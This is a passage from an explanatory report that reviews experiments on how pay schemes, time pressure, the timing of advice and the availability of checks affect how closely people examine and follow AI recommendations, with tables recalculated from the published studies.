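Adding the copied or matching answers to the accepted ones gives the share of final answers that agreed with the AI. It is unclear whether the published matching rates are shares of all photographs or only of those people chose to solve. If they are shares of all photographs, 64% to 66% of final answers agreed with the AI under every scheme, using the simple averages for acceptance. If they cover only those people chose to solve, the figure is 54% to 57%. In both cases, the bonuses changed which button people pressed much more than how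 often their final answers agreed with the AI.

### Correct answers per session

Accuracy is the share of completed photographs that people label correctly, so it excludes the ones they never reach. Multiplying accuracy by the number completed gives a rough estimate of how much correct work each scheme produced. The estimates in the table were calculated for this report from the published averages, and Holstein and colleagues do not report them. They do not account for any difference in accuracy between faster and slower participants.

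| Out of 30 photographs | Standard pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.3 | 17.0 | 15.4 |
| Wrong | 9.0 | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| Not reached | 4.7 | 3.1 | 6.4 |

The targeted bonus had the highest accuracy but produced the fewest correct answers. Based on simple averages across the three types of photograph, it produced 16.1 correct answers, practically the same as the 16.3 under standard pay, while the flat bonus produced 17.3. These differences are small, and the accuracy figures are uncertain.

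The best scheme also depends on how much harm mistakes do. The targeted bonus produced about 0.9 fewer right answers than standard pay, but also about 0.9 fewer wrong ones. If a mistake does more harm than a right answer does good, the targeted bonus is better than both other schemes.

The photographs that people did not reach account for nearly all the difference in correct answers. If participants had accepted the AI's label for each of these, and the AI had been right on half, the total would have been 18.6 correct answers under all three schemes. Accepting takes very little time, so participants who ran out of time could have earned more by saving the last few seconds to accept the remaining labels.

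### What an employer would need to use such a bonus

The targeted bonus needs an AI whose confidence is well calibrated. If the AI is confident in wrong answers, people won't be offered the bonus in cases where they could correct it. Low confidence is also only a rough guide to where people can help, because they may find the same cases hard. Five of the 30 photographs were hard for both people and the AI.

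The employer must also find out which answers were right. The researchers knew the correct label for every photograph in the experiment, but an employer who knew every answer would not need the worker. Checking a random sample takes less work but requires a larger bonus. If the employer checks one case in ten, the bonus on each checked case must be 60p to give the worker the same expected reward as 6p on every case.

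Holstein and colleagues suggest that medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation are good candidates for such a bonus scheme, because organisations in these fields record individual decisions and can often learn later whether they were right. They expect the scheme to be harder to apply where quality is subjective, decisions must be immediate, results take a long time to appear or workers earn fixed salaries. They also argue that workers should know when a bonus is available, have a say in the scheme and receive fair pay for the extra mental effort.

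An employer could prevent copying by hiding the AI's answer on bonus cases until the worker has answered. This is possible with the targeted bonus because the employer knows in advance which cases carry it. But workers could then no longer save time on those cases by accepting a good recommendation.

Another option, proposed in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026), is to show workers some cases in which the AI's answer is deliberately wrong and pay them a bonus for each one they correct. A worker who copies the AI earns no bonus on these cases.

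Yin and colleagues designed this scheme because paying workers for accuracy gives them less reason to check an AI's answers as the AI improves. In their model, the AI is wrong with probability p, and a worker who makes effort e catches a mistake with probability q(e). The final answer is then right with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). When p is small, effort hardly changes that probability, so it adds little to the worker's expected pay. They proved that if pay depends only on which answers are right, the amount needed to keep people checking grows without limit as p approaches zero. Spot checks and bonuses for high overall accuracy do not avoid the problem.

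Suppose checking a case takes workers effort worth 1p and always catches a mistake. If the AI is wrong one time in five, a reward of 5p per right answer is just enough to make checking worthwhile. If it is wrong one time in a hundred, the reward must be £1. But if the employer plants mistakes in one case out of 20 and pays workers a 20p bonus for each one they correct, that is enough however accurate the AI is. The bonuses cost the employer an average of 1p per case.

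Planted mistakes reduce throughput, because workers spend time on cases whose answers the employer already knows. Planted mistakes also work only if workers cannot recognise them without checking. Yin and colleagues therefore suggest reusing mistakes the AI has made. They tested their scheme on simulated rational workers, so how real people would respond is unknown.

The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on the same problem of paying people to check a highly accurate AI. They found that an organisation may rationally prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people more engaged. Checking costs less when the AI is predictably strong on some tasks and weak on others, because people can concentrate on the cases where it is likely to fail.

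## Experiments that vary how much time people have

An employer can change how much people check AI recommendations without changing their pay, by giving them more or less time for each case. In theory, people who are short of time should accept more advice, because every extra second they spend on one case is lost to the others. The experiments partly support this, but they also suggest that the timing of the advice matters. When people have already answered before they see the advice, keeping their answer is faster than reconsidering it, so a deadline may make them follow the AI less.

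### Treating aliens with and without a timer

The most detailed evidence comes from the alien puzzles of Swaroop and colleagues. Each alien has symptoms and its own rules linking them to medicines. In one puzzle, the alien is thirsty, vomiting and bloated, and has a migraine and brain fog. Under its rules, brain fog leads to low blood pressure, and low blood pressure with migraine, thirst and bloating is treated with tranquillisers. Vitamins are also a valid treatment, but they use only three symptoms, while tranquillisers use four.

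The best medicine scored 1, a valid but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so its average score was 0.70. It also gave a reason, such as "low blood pressure". The reason made it fairly easy to confirm that a medicine was valid, but people had to check the other medicines too to confirm that it was the best. Following inferior or wrong advice counted as over-reliance.

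The experiment assigned people to four groups. One had no AI, one saw the AI's advice before answering, and one answered before seeing the advice. In the fourth group, each puzzle used one of these three arrangements, chosen at random. Pay was flat apart from a $3 prize, and there was no penalty for ignoring the timers.

The 159 people in Experiment 1 worked four five-minute shifts, with timers on the screen in every other shift. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for shifts without timers first, then for shifts with them.

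| Experiment 1 | Average score | Seconds per alien | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.58 → 0.59 | 63 → 41 | – |
| Advice first | 0.74 → 0.72 | 48 → 39 | 51% → 56% |
| Answer first | 0.75 → 0.75 | 65 → 56 | 37% → 42% |
| Mixed | 0.70 → 0.65 | 61 → 44 | 59% → 65% |

People worked faster with timers, but timers did not significantly increase over-reliance among those who saw the advice first. This comparison probably understates the effect of timers, because people kept the habits they had formed while using them. Those who started without timers were slower in that first shift than in their later untimed shift, which came after they had worked with timers.

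### More over-reliance with similar accuracy

Experiment 2 avoided this problem by giving each of 316 people a single 20-minute shift, either with timers throughout or without them.

| Experiment 2 | Average score | Seconds per alien | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Answer first | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
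| Mixed | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

When the advice came first, people who never saw a timer took 76 seconds per alien. In Experiment 1, people took only 48 seconds in the shifts without timers, which fits the idea that they had carried over a faster pace from the timed shifts.

Without timers, the three AI conditions had similar scores, speeds and levels of over-reliance. With timers, people who saw the advice first were significantly faster and over-relied significantly more than those in the other two AI conditions, but their scores were still similar. The timers raised over-reliance in the advice-first group from 41% to 59%.

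Accuracy could stay nearly the same because much of the extra over-reliance may have lowered scores only slightly. The advice was imperfect in about 40% of cases, so the increase means people followed imperfect advice in roughly 7 more cases out of 100. If the AI had recommended an inferior medicine in all seven and people would otherwise have found the best one, the average score would fall by about 0.04, and it actually fell by 0.03. Some people may also have stopped at the first valid medicine they found, without being influenced by the AI. The over-reliance figure combines inferior and wrong advice, so it does not show how often the timers led people to prescribe something that would not work.

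The timers increased throughput far more than they reduced accuracy. At the average speeds, a person who saw the advice first would treat about 16 aliens in 20 minutes without timers and 29 with them, raising their total score from about 12 to about 22. Without AI, the total would rise from about 9 to 14, even though the average score per alien fell sharply. Nobody earned more for working faster, so the instructions and the countdown alone had a large effect.

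The mixed group's results are another reason to be careful when comparing studies. Without timers, people in this group over-relied on advice that came first more than people who always received advice first did. Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect, since people relied more on help they did not always get. With timers, the effect disappeared, perhaps because people were already relying heavily on the AI.

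### Score per minute

Dividing the average score by the average time gives a rough estimate of how much good work each arrangement produced per unit of time. Averaging each person's own rate could give a somewhat different figure.

| Score per minute | Experiment 1, timers | Experiment 2, no timers | Experiment 2, timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Advice first | 1.11 | 0.61 | 1.08 |
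| Answer first | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Mixed | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.81 |

With timers, people who saw the AI's advice first produced about 30% to 40% more per minute than people who answered first. In Experiment 1, people who answered first produced slightly less per minute than people without AI, although their average score was much higher (0.75 versus 0.59). In Experiment 2, they produced more per minute than people without AI. Only about 20 people worked without AI in Experiment 1, and about 20 in each half of Experiment 2, so how they compare with the other groups is uncertain.

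Score per minute suits someone with an endless queue of patients. For other situations, the value of a case can be written as

score − w × minutes spent,

where w is what a minute is worth, measured in points. The next table applies this to the timed shifts of Experiment 1. Its last row adds an imaginary person who accepts every recommendation in five seconds.

| | w = 0 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
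| No AI | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Advice first | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Answer first | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Accept everything at once | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

Answering before seeing the advice took 17 seconds longer than seeing the advice first and added 0.03 to the score. The difference was not statistically significant, so answering first may not have improved the score at all. If the gain is real, answering first is better only when a minute is worth less than about 0.11 points. At that rate, a person would have to be willing to spend more than nine minutes to turn a useless prescription into the best one, which is reasonable for a serious illness but too long for routine work.

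The imaginary person does best when a minute is worth more than about 0.06 points. They would score more than 8 points a minute, over seven times the best rate of any group. Real participants who saw the advice first spent around 40 seconds on each alien and scored only slightly more than the AI would have scored alone.

Participants had little reason to behave like the imaginary person, since pay was flat and the instructions emphasised treating patients correctly. The researchers also removed anyone who answered at least three puzzles in under three seconds each, which would exclude the people who most readily accepted recommendations. The scoring favours acceptance, because a wrong medicine scores zero, the same as no medicine. If wrong prescriptions counted as harm, accepting everything would score much worse.

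### People who over-rely consistently

Some people over-relied on the AI throughout. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two equal groups by how often they followed imperfect advice. In Experiment 2, a person's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten, both with and without timers. The published statistics imply that just over two thirds of people stayed in the same group, compared with the half expected by chance. Classifying workers by their first ten minutes would therefore misplace nearly a third of them.

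The researchers used questionnaires to ask about five broad personality traits, enjoyment of effortful thinking and performance under time pressure, but none of the answers significantly predicted who would over-rely on the AI. They used only a few questions for each trait, so they could have missed a modest link.

The people who over-relied less did better than both the AI and unaided participants (complementary performance), but the others did not. Measuring over-reliance and scores over the same period makes this comparison partly circular, because people who follow less bad advice will score higher. The researchers therefore also classified people by their over-reliance in the first half of the session and compared their scores in the second. With timers, the group that had over-relied less still did better than both the AI and unaided people in all three AI conditions.

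Swaroop and colleagues suggest that over-reliance may be an individual trait, but skill at the puzzles could explain much of the same pattern. A person who can quickly find the best medicine will rarely agree with an inferior recommendation in either half of the session, and will score well without paying special attention to the AI. Researchers would need to measure how well each person does the puzzles alone to separate the two explanations.

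Whatever its cause, the difference could help designers decide when to show the advice. In the mixed group with timers, people who over-relied more scored about 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when they answered first. On easy puzzles, answering first only slowed them down. People who over-relied less did about equally well either way and were usually faster with advice first. This was an exploratory analysis of small groups, and nobody has yet tested new participants on a system that adapts the timing of advice to the person and the puzzle.

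### More time where the AI is unsure

Another option is to still show the advice first but give people more time on the cases where they are most likely to improve on it. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested this with predictions of whether students would pass or fail a course. Participants saw facts about each student, such as past failures and absences, together with the AI's prediction. They could not move on until the time ran out, so they gained nothing by working quickly, and their pay included a bonus meant to encourage accuracy.

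The first experiment tested whether extra time reduces over-reliance. After 15 practice cases, 47 people each made 36 predictions, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each one. In eight cases, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction. People rejected 48% of these mistakes when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The trend was statistically significant, though the 95% range for the effect of 15 extra seconds runs from about 2 to 27 percentage points.

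Extra time made no visible difference in the other 28 cases. People rejected about 10% of those predictions at every time limit, although the published accuracy figure implies that seven of them were wrong. More time helps people catch a mistake only if they know something that contradicts the AI's prediction. They did for the planted mistakes, which conflicted with what they had learned during practice. The AI's natural mistakes were probably on students who looked likely to pass but failed, or who looked likely to fail but passed.

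Rastogi and colleagues then worked out how to divide a fixed amount of time among cases. They assumed that extra time improves accuracy only when the AI's confidence is low. Under that assumption, people should spend the shortest practical time on high-confidence cases and the rest on low-confidence ones. If half the cases are of each kind and people have an average of 17.5 seconds per case, spending the minimum of 10 seconds on each high-confidence case leaves 25 seconds for each low-confidence case.

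To test the plan, the researchers had 479 people make 40 predictions each. They withheld three useful facts from the AI to give people a chance to improve on it. The AI was right 60% of the time.

| | Right overall | Right when the AI was wrong and unsure |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| About 17.5 seconds for every case | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
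| 25 seconds when the AI was unsure, otherwise 10 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Extra time alone barely helped people catch the AI's low-confidence mistakes. When participants also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high, they caught significantly more. No group saw the confidence label with equal time for every case, so the label alone may explain the improvement. Even in the best condition, people were far less accurate on these cases than people who had the same 25 seconds and no AI.

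The plan's assumption that less time would increase agreement with the AI on high-confidence cases also looks doubtful. People who had only 10 seconds for these cases agreed with the AI on 84% of them, compared with about 88% in the groups that averaged 17.5 seconds. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the people given 10 seconds had learned to distrust the AI because they spent most of their time on its weakest predictions without knowing why.

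### Pressure before and after the advice

In both of these advice-first experiments, people with less time followed more bad advice. The results differ when people answer before seeing the advice. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, gave people spatial reasoning and count estimation tasks. They separately varied how long people had to give a first answer and how long they had to reconsider it after seeing the AI's suggestion. The effect of a shorter first stage depended on the task. People with more time in the second stage were more likely to follow the AI.

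This conflicts with the answer-first results of Swaroop and colleagues, where timers raised over-reliance slightly, from 36% to 44% in Experiment 2. Different measures may explain part of the conflict, because Cao and colleagues looked at whether people followed suggestions in general, while the alien experiments counted only imperfect suggestions. The alien experiments also timed both stages, with a recommended 60 seconds for the first answer and 20 for the revision. People who rush their first answer are more often wrong and so have more reason to switch, but rushing the revision gives them less chance to do so. These effects could partly cancel out.

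Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants judged whether both photographs showed the same person, then saw the result from a simulated facial recognition system and gave a final answer. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time. Only the viewing time was limited; participants could take as long as they liked to answer, but the photographs did not reappear. The first column of figures is calculated from the published averages.

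| Viewing time | First answer right | Final answer right | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

The system helped most when people had only two seconds to look, and people changed their answers more often then. Hua and colleagues point out that people also had more wrong answers to change. The share of changed answers divided by the share of wrong first answers was 48% at two seconds, 49% at five and 46% at ten. People therefore seem to have been almost equally willing to switch however long they had to look, and the "automation reliance" in the paper's title rose mostly because they disagreed with the system more often.

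When the system was wrong, its advice cut participants' accuracy by 44% of its initial level at a viewing time of two seconds and by 31% at ten. This difference was not statistically significant, but the system made only two mistakes at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Participants lost far more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. Anyone who had accepted every verdict would have been right 92.3% of the time, but average final accuracy stayed below 80% at all three viewing times.

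In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Each time, they had a time limit for half of the images. They relied on the AI significantly more with a time limit than without one, as measured on a scale where 0 means ignoring its estimate and 1 means adopting it.

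About 7% of the AI-assisted estimates moved from the right side of a clinically important 25% threshold to the wrong side after bad advice. Under time limits, such changes were no more frequent, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

The reliance scale can register a change that the AI did not cause. It divides the change from the expert's first estimate to the final one by the sum of that change and the final estimate's distance from the AI's. An expert who said 40% the first time and 30% two weeks later would score 0.25 if the AI's figure was 60%, even though the expert had moved away from the AI's figure. Estimates made in a hurry probably vary more, which alone would raise the score. In a regression analysis, the AI's figure also had more weight under time limits, but a group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much the experts' estimates changed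 anyway.

An automated aid does not always make up for the accuracy people lose when they hurry. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports an experiment in which screeners were 90.4% accurate under low time pressure and 83.7% accurate under high time pressure. They were slightly less accurate with an automated aid (86.3%) than without one (88.3%).

In the alien and face-matching experiments, how much time pressure increased reliance depended on the timing of the advice or on how reliance was counted. *Offloading Score* (2026) nevertheless cites both experiments as part of "robust evidence" that time pressure increases reliance, and uses that link to validate a measure of how much of a programming task people hand over to AI tools. The researchers gave 20 people one hour to build a web application and another 20 people four hours, and expected a valid measure to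 be higher in the one-hour group. Because the effect varied in the two cited experiments, a valid measure might not always be higher under time pressure.

### When the AI is fast or slow

The AI's speed can matter as well as the person's deadline. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), 17 people in a virtual-reality task watched the view from a drone flying over dim terrain. When an object came into view, a marker appeared over it and turned red if the AI classified it as a target or blue if it did not. People had 2.5 seconds to give their own verdict, and later answers did not count.

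A fast AI coloured the marker immediately and was right 78% of the time, while a slow one took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time.

| | Fast AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| People right when the AI was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| People right when the AI was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| People right overall, estimated | 79% | 87% |
| AI right | 78% | 90% |

Baker and colleagues conclude that instant advice causes "blind compliance", while a delay lets people form their own view first. The experiment cannot establish this, because the slower AI was also more accurate. Its accuracy should, if anything, have made people more likely to follow its mistakes, so the delay is a plausible reason they performed better with it. But on some trials, participants may have answered before the slower AI's colour appeared, without seeing the false cue they were counted as resisting.

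The same possibility affects the study's most dramatic result. The researchers report that, with false cues, eight-person teams were right 74.1% of the time with the fast AI and 100% with the slow one. These teams never worked together. The researchers formed every possible group of eight from the same 17 participants, who had done the task separately, and combined their recorded answers, weighting them by response time. If eight people are each right 61% of the time and make independent mistakes, a simple majority vote would be right only about 73% of the time. The perfect score may therefore depend on favouring quick answers, some of which people could have given before the false cue arrived.

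The paper also describes its six blocks of trials in two incompatible ways, first as split between the fast and slow AIs and later as split between low and high workload. A clearer test would use equally accurate AIs and separate answers given before the cue from those given after it.

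## Experiments in which people choose whether to seek more information

Some experiments record whether people choose to look for more information before they decide. People generally check less when the AI seems reliable, which is often sensible. But people who open the information that would expose a mistake can still miss the mistake.

### Learning where the AI fails

In the assembly-line game, the "compute" button works as a perfect check with a fixed price. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used the game to study how people learn when an AI makes mistakes. Accepting the verdict of the AI, called Marvin, earns 4 cents or loses 16, while computing earns nothing. If p is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting is worth an average of

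4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents.

This is zero when p is 16/20, so the break-even accuracy is 80%.

Players gain most by applying this threshold to each kind of object separately. Suppose that 20 of 100 objects are small circles, and that Marvin gets all of these wrong and everything else right. A player who accepts every verdict earns 320 cents and loses 320, for a net gain of zero. A player who computes every answer also earns nothing. But a player who computes only the small circles and accepts Marvin's other verdicts earns 320 cents.

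Players got closer to the best possible strategy over many rounds, though this could be slow. The AI, Marvin, failed on all small circles, but one player first learned to override it only on small red ones. The player then lost money on small blue circles, learned to override those too, and made another mistake on a red one. Most of this player's wrong decisions came before round 45.

Players learned simpler patterns of failure more easily. They earned more when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more features.

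Consistent failures were also easier to learn. The table shows the four versions of the game that varied consistency and the average value of accepting, calculated from the payoffs. "Risky" objects have the features that make Marvin likely to fail.

| Marvin wrong on risky objects | Marvin wrong on other objects | Value of accepting, risky objects | Value of accepting, other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
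| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | 4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | 4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | 4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | 1 cent |

In the first three versions, the share of players making the best choice rose towards 100%. In the last version, it stayed close to 50%. Bansal and colleagues conclude that players struggled to learn the pattern when Marvin could fail on any object. Another possible reason is that players had little to gain by learning to accept Marvin's verdict on the other objects, which was worth only 1 cent on average. More than half of players would also see at least one mistake in the first five of these objects, and someone who has seen Marvin get four out of five right has no reason to prefer accepting to computing.

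The results probably overstate how well people learn. The researchers hired 25 people for each version and removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude those who were not making an effort, but some of those removed may have tried and failed to find the pattern.

### Less effort, but too little weight on the AI

Real checks take an uncertain amount of time and can give the wrong answer. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025) studied this kind of checking with statements based on Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. Participants saw a statement, an AI's estimate of the chance that it was true, and a link to a Google search on the subject. They could look up anything before giving their own estimate. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct verdict, and more accurate estimates improved their chance of winning $20.

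In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They were right 73.5% of the time, about as often as if they had always followed the AI (73.3%). When the AI's estimate was 50%, and so gave no guidance, people were still right 62% of the time. But when the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it.

The researchers measured effort by how long participants spent on each statement, whether they clicked the Google link, and whether they reported using an outside source. Participants spent an average of 47 seconds on each statement. They clicked the link for 36% of statements but reported using outside sources for 64%. Some probably searched in another window, and others may have exaggerated.

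People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true. They were also less likely to click the link or use other sources. A second stage, with new participants, tested the AI's effect more directly by showing its estimate for some statements and hiding it for others. Seeing the estimate reduced each of the three measures of effort by roughly 8% to 11%.

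An AI's estimate can lead people to check less, yet they can still give that estimate too little weight, because they first decide how much evidence to gather and then how much to trust that evidence. Both can happen on the same statement. In an invented example, the AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, or odds of 4 to 1, so a participant only glances at the search results, which suggest that the statement is false.

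Suppose quick looks like this are right 65% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The search then favours "false" by 65 to 35, or about 1.9 to 1. Dividing 4 by 1.9 leaves odds of about 2.2 to 1 that the statement is true, a chance of 68%. But if the participant believes quick looks are right 85% of the time, the same calculation gives a 41% chance, so they answer "false" and wrongly overrule the AI after it has saved them time.

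The participants were overconfident in their own information. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16% were false. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that people who combined the evidence perfectly would have been right 2.2 percentage points more often. Correcting the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, and correcting their distrust of the AI by only 0.1. These estimates assume that everyone combines evidence in the same way, and the researchers had not preregistered them.

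The researchers estimated that the reduced effort lowered the accuracy of people's own information by only 0.1 percentage points overall, but by 2.7 points when the AI rated a statement as less than 25% likely to be true. The reduced effort is consistent with the models of search after advice, in which a person who already has a confident recommendation has less reason to keep looking.

### Letting the AI decide the clear cases

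People often overruled the AI when it was confident and right, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend letting the AI decide alone when it is confident. People would decide only the uncertain cases, where the AI's estimate is between 33% and 69%, and would see that estimate. The second stage tested this arrangement and several others. The times in the table are averages over all statements, including those the AI decided alone.

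| Who decides | Right | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| The AI | 73.3% | None |
| The AI if confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| The AI if confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

For 1,000 statements, dividing the work as recommended gives 749 right answers in 5.6 hours. If people decide every statement with the AI's help, they get 723 right in 12.4 hours.

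Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain statements hardly affects accuracy. The arrangement that shows it produces two more right answers per 1,000, which could be due to chance. An estimate near 50% tells people little. This arrangement also takes over an hour more work, probably because people decide more of the statements, those with estimates from 33% to 69%, compared with 39% to 68% when the estimate is hidden.

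The AI alone gets 733 of 1,000 answers right. People add about 15 more right answers, and each one takes around 20 minutes of work. That may be worthwhile for a newspaper checking a serious accusation, but probably not for routine posts on a website.

If people must make every decision, Agarwal and colleagues recommend always showing them the estimate. A display with only three possible estimates, like a traffic light, worked just as well.

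The AI in this experiment was GPT-4o without internet access. A more accurate AI would be uncertain about fewer statements and leave less work for people. The arrangement also depends on well-calibrated estimates, which the researchers got by adjusting GPT-4o's raw scores against the official answers. But when they reviewed 50 statements, they disagreed with the official answer on three and found another three ambiguous or impossible to settle.

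### Judging an AI before and after seeing its answer

Sometimes the extra information is the AI's own answer. In the "I don't know" studies, Marcoccia and colleagues found that people asked for it less often when money was at stake. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied how the same teams decided whether to let an AI answer without first seeing what it would say, and whether to use an AI answer they had seen. Nine teams, with a total of 23 experienced trivia players, played 24 matches. Before each round, a team picked two AIs from a pool.

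In one type of question, any human or AI player could interrupt to answer. A right answer earned 10 points, and a wrong one given before the question ended lost 5. Any wrong answer barred the whole team from trying again. Teams could not review an AI's answer before it was given, but they could mute an AI for the rest of the game.

Counting only these points, an early answer is worth giving if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. The AIs were right in about 71% of their attempts, but muting one could still make sense because its wrong answers used up the team's only attempt when a human teammate might have known the answer. Human players were right in 80% of their attempts.

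Gor and colleagues compared the timing of each decision to mute with the best moment in hindsight. They found that 9% came at that moment, 73% came too late, and 18% came too early, by an average of 9.8 questions in a game of 20. (The paper also reports that muting came 3.4 questions too early on average. But the average would be only 1.8 even if the late decisions counted as zero, and including their delays would lower it further.) Despite the poor timing, eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have by never muting.

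In the other type of question, each team agreed on an answer, saw an answer from each of its two AIs with a confidence rating and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.6% of the time and their final answers 81.4%. Always choosing the better of the two AI answers would have been right 77.5% of the time, so the teams achieved complementary performance.

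Gor and colleagues report that teams gave up a right first answer for an AI's wrong one only 1.5% of the time, and missed 3.7% of their opportunities to replace a wrong answer with an AI's right one. However, the published totals add up only if the 3.7% is a share of all questions. Teams were wrong while at least one AI was right on 37.9% of questions, so they appear to have missed about 10% of these opportunities.

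Teams made errors much more often when an AI seemed to confirm a mistake. When one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to switch to the right answer about 60% of the time. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams gave up a right first answer more than 10% of the time.

When teams revised their answers, they relied mainly on agreement between the AIs (55% of decisions) and on their own knowledge (35%). They rarely used the confidence ratings, and were right only 52% of the time when they did. One developer's AI might give a confidence rating of 90% where another's gave 70%, without being more accurate.

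The error rates for the two types of question are not directly comparable, because muting an AI affects every later question in the game and the researchers judged its timing with perfect hindsight. Still, teams that could see the answers had much more information, such as whether the two AIs agreed. Reading and discussing those answers took time that teams did not have when racing to answer first.

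### Checking the data and missing the mistake

Older research on automation recorded checking in more detail, because participants had to click on each instrument to read it. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something failed, they had to find the cause and order a repair. Three groups had an automated aid that suggested a diagnosis, and the aids differed in how much of the repair they then planned or carried out. A fourth group had no aid.

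The researchers warned the students that the aid could be wrong and told them to check its diagnoses. On average, the students completed 93.5% of the readings and tests needed to confirm a diagnosis. They checked slightly less when it took more work, completing 97.6% of the checks when a fault needed two readings and 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system.

The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

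Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened everything they needed to see that it was wrong, so failure to check explains only part of this. Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues compare this to "looking but not seeing". They also suggest that some people notice contradictory information but discount it because they trust the aid.

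A record of which readings people open can therefore make checking look more effective than it is. Manzey and colleagues summarise earlier experiments with the same kind of task, in which between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of those people had not checked everything. More checking could have prevented more errors in those experiments than in the 2012 experiment, where nearly everyone already checked.

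Even so, the aid improved accuracy overall and made repairs faster. Students with an aid correctly diagnosed almost all of the other 18 faults, compared with about 91% for those without one. Across all 19 faults, that comes to about 18.6 correct diagnoses with an aid and 17.3 without. The aid failed rarely enough that over-reliance did not cancel the benefit, though in a real spacecraft one wrong diagnosis could matter more than all the others.

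Experiencing one kind of failure may not make people more careful about another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some of their 24 participants experience missed alarms during training and only told the others that failures could happen. The first group monitored the alarms better and overlooked fewer faults, but did not check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly or follow fewer wrong ones. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. But the result is similar to that of the assembly-line player who learned about small red circles and was then caught out by small blue ones.

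### How often people check chatbot answers

Chatbot users seem to check far less than the engineering students did. In a user study of several chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people seldom looked at the references. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, where people hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. Users were still highly satisfied, including with chatbots whose references were less accurate.

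The difference is unsurprising because the students had hours of training, were explicitly told to check, and could open the instruments with a click. A chatbot's reference may lead to a long page where the relevant sentence is hard to find quickly.

Click rates can also understate how much people check, because some checking happens elsewhere. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, used a browser extension to record every page that 199 people opened while answering six factual questions. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time, and a button that opened a Google search. Participants could also use other websites and chatbots. The chatbot's links made up only 1% of the pages they visited, not counting AI tools, so a study that counted only clicks on those links would have missed almost all the checking.

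Some participants checked every answer and others checked none. Their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, were a better predictor of whether they checked than anything about the particular answer. This is a poor way to divide effort, because always checking wastes time on right answers and never checking misses all the wrong ones.

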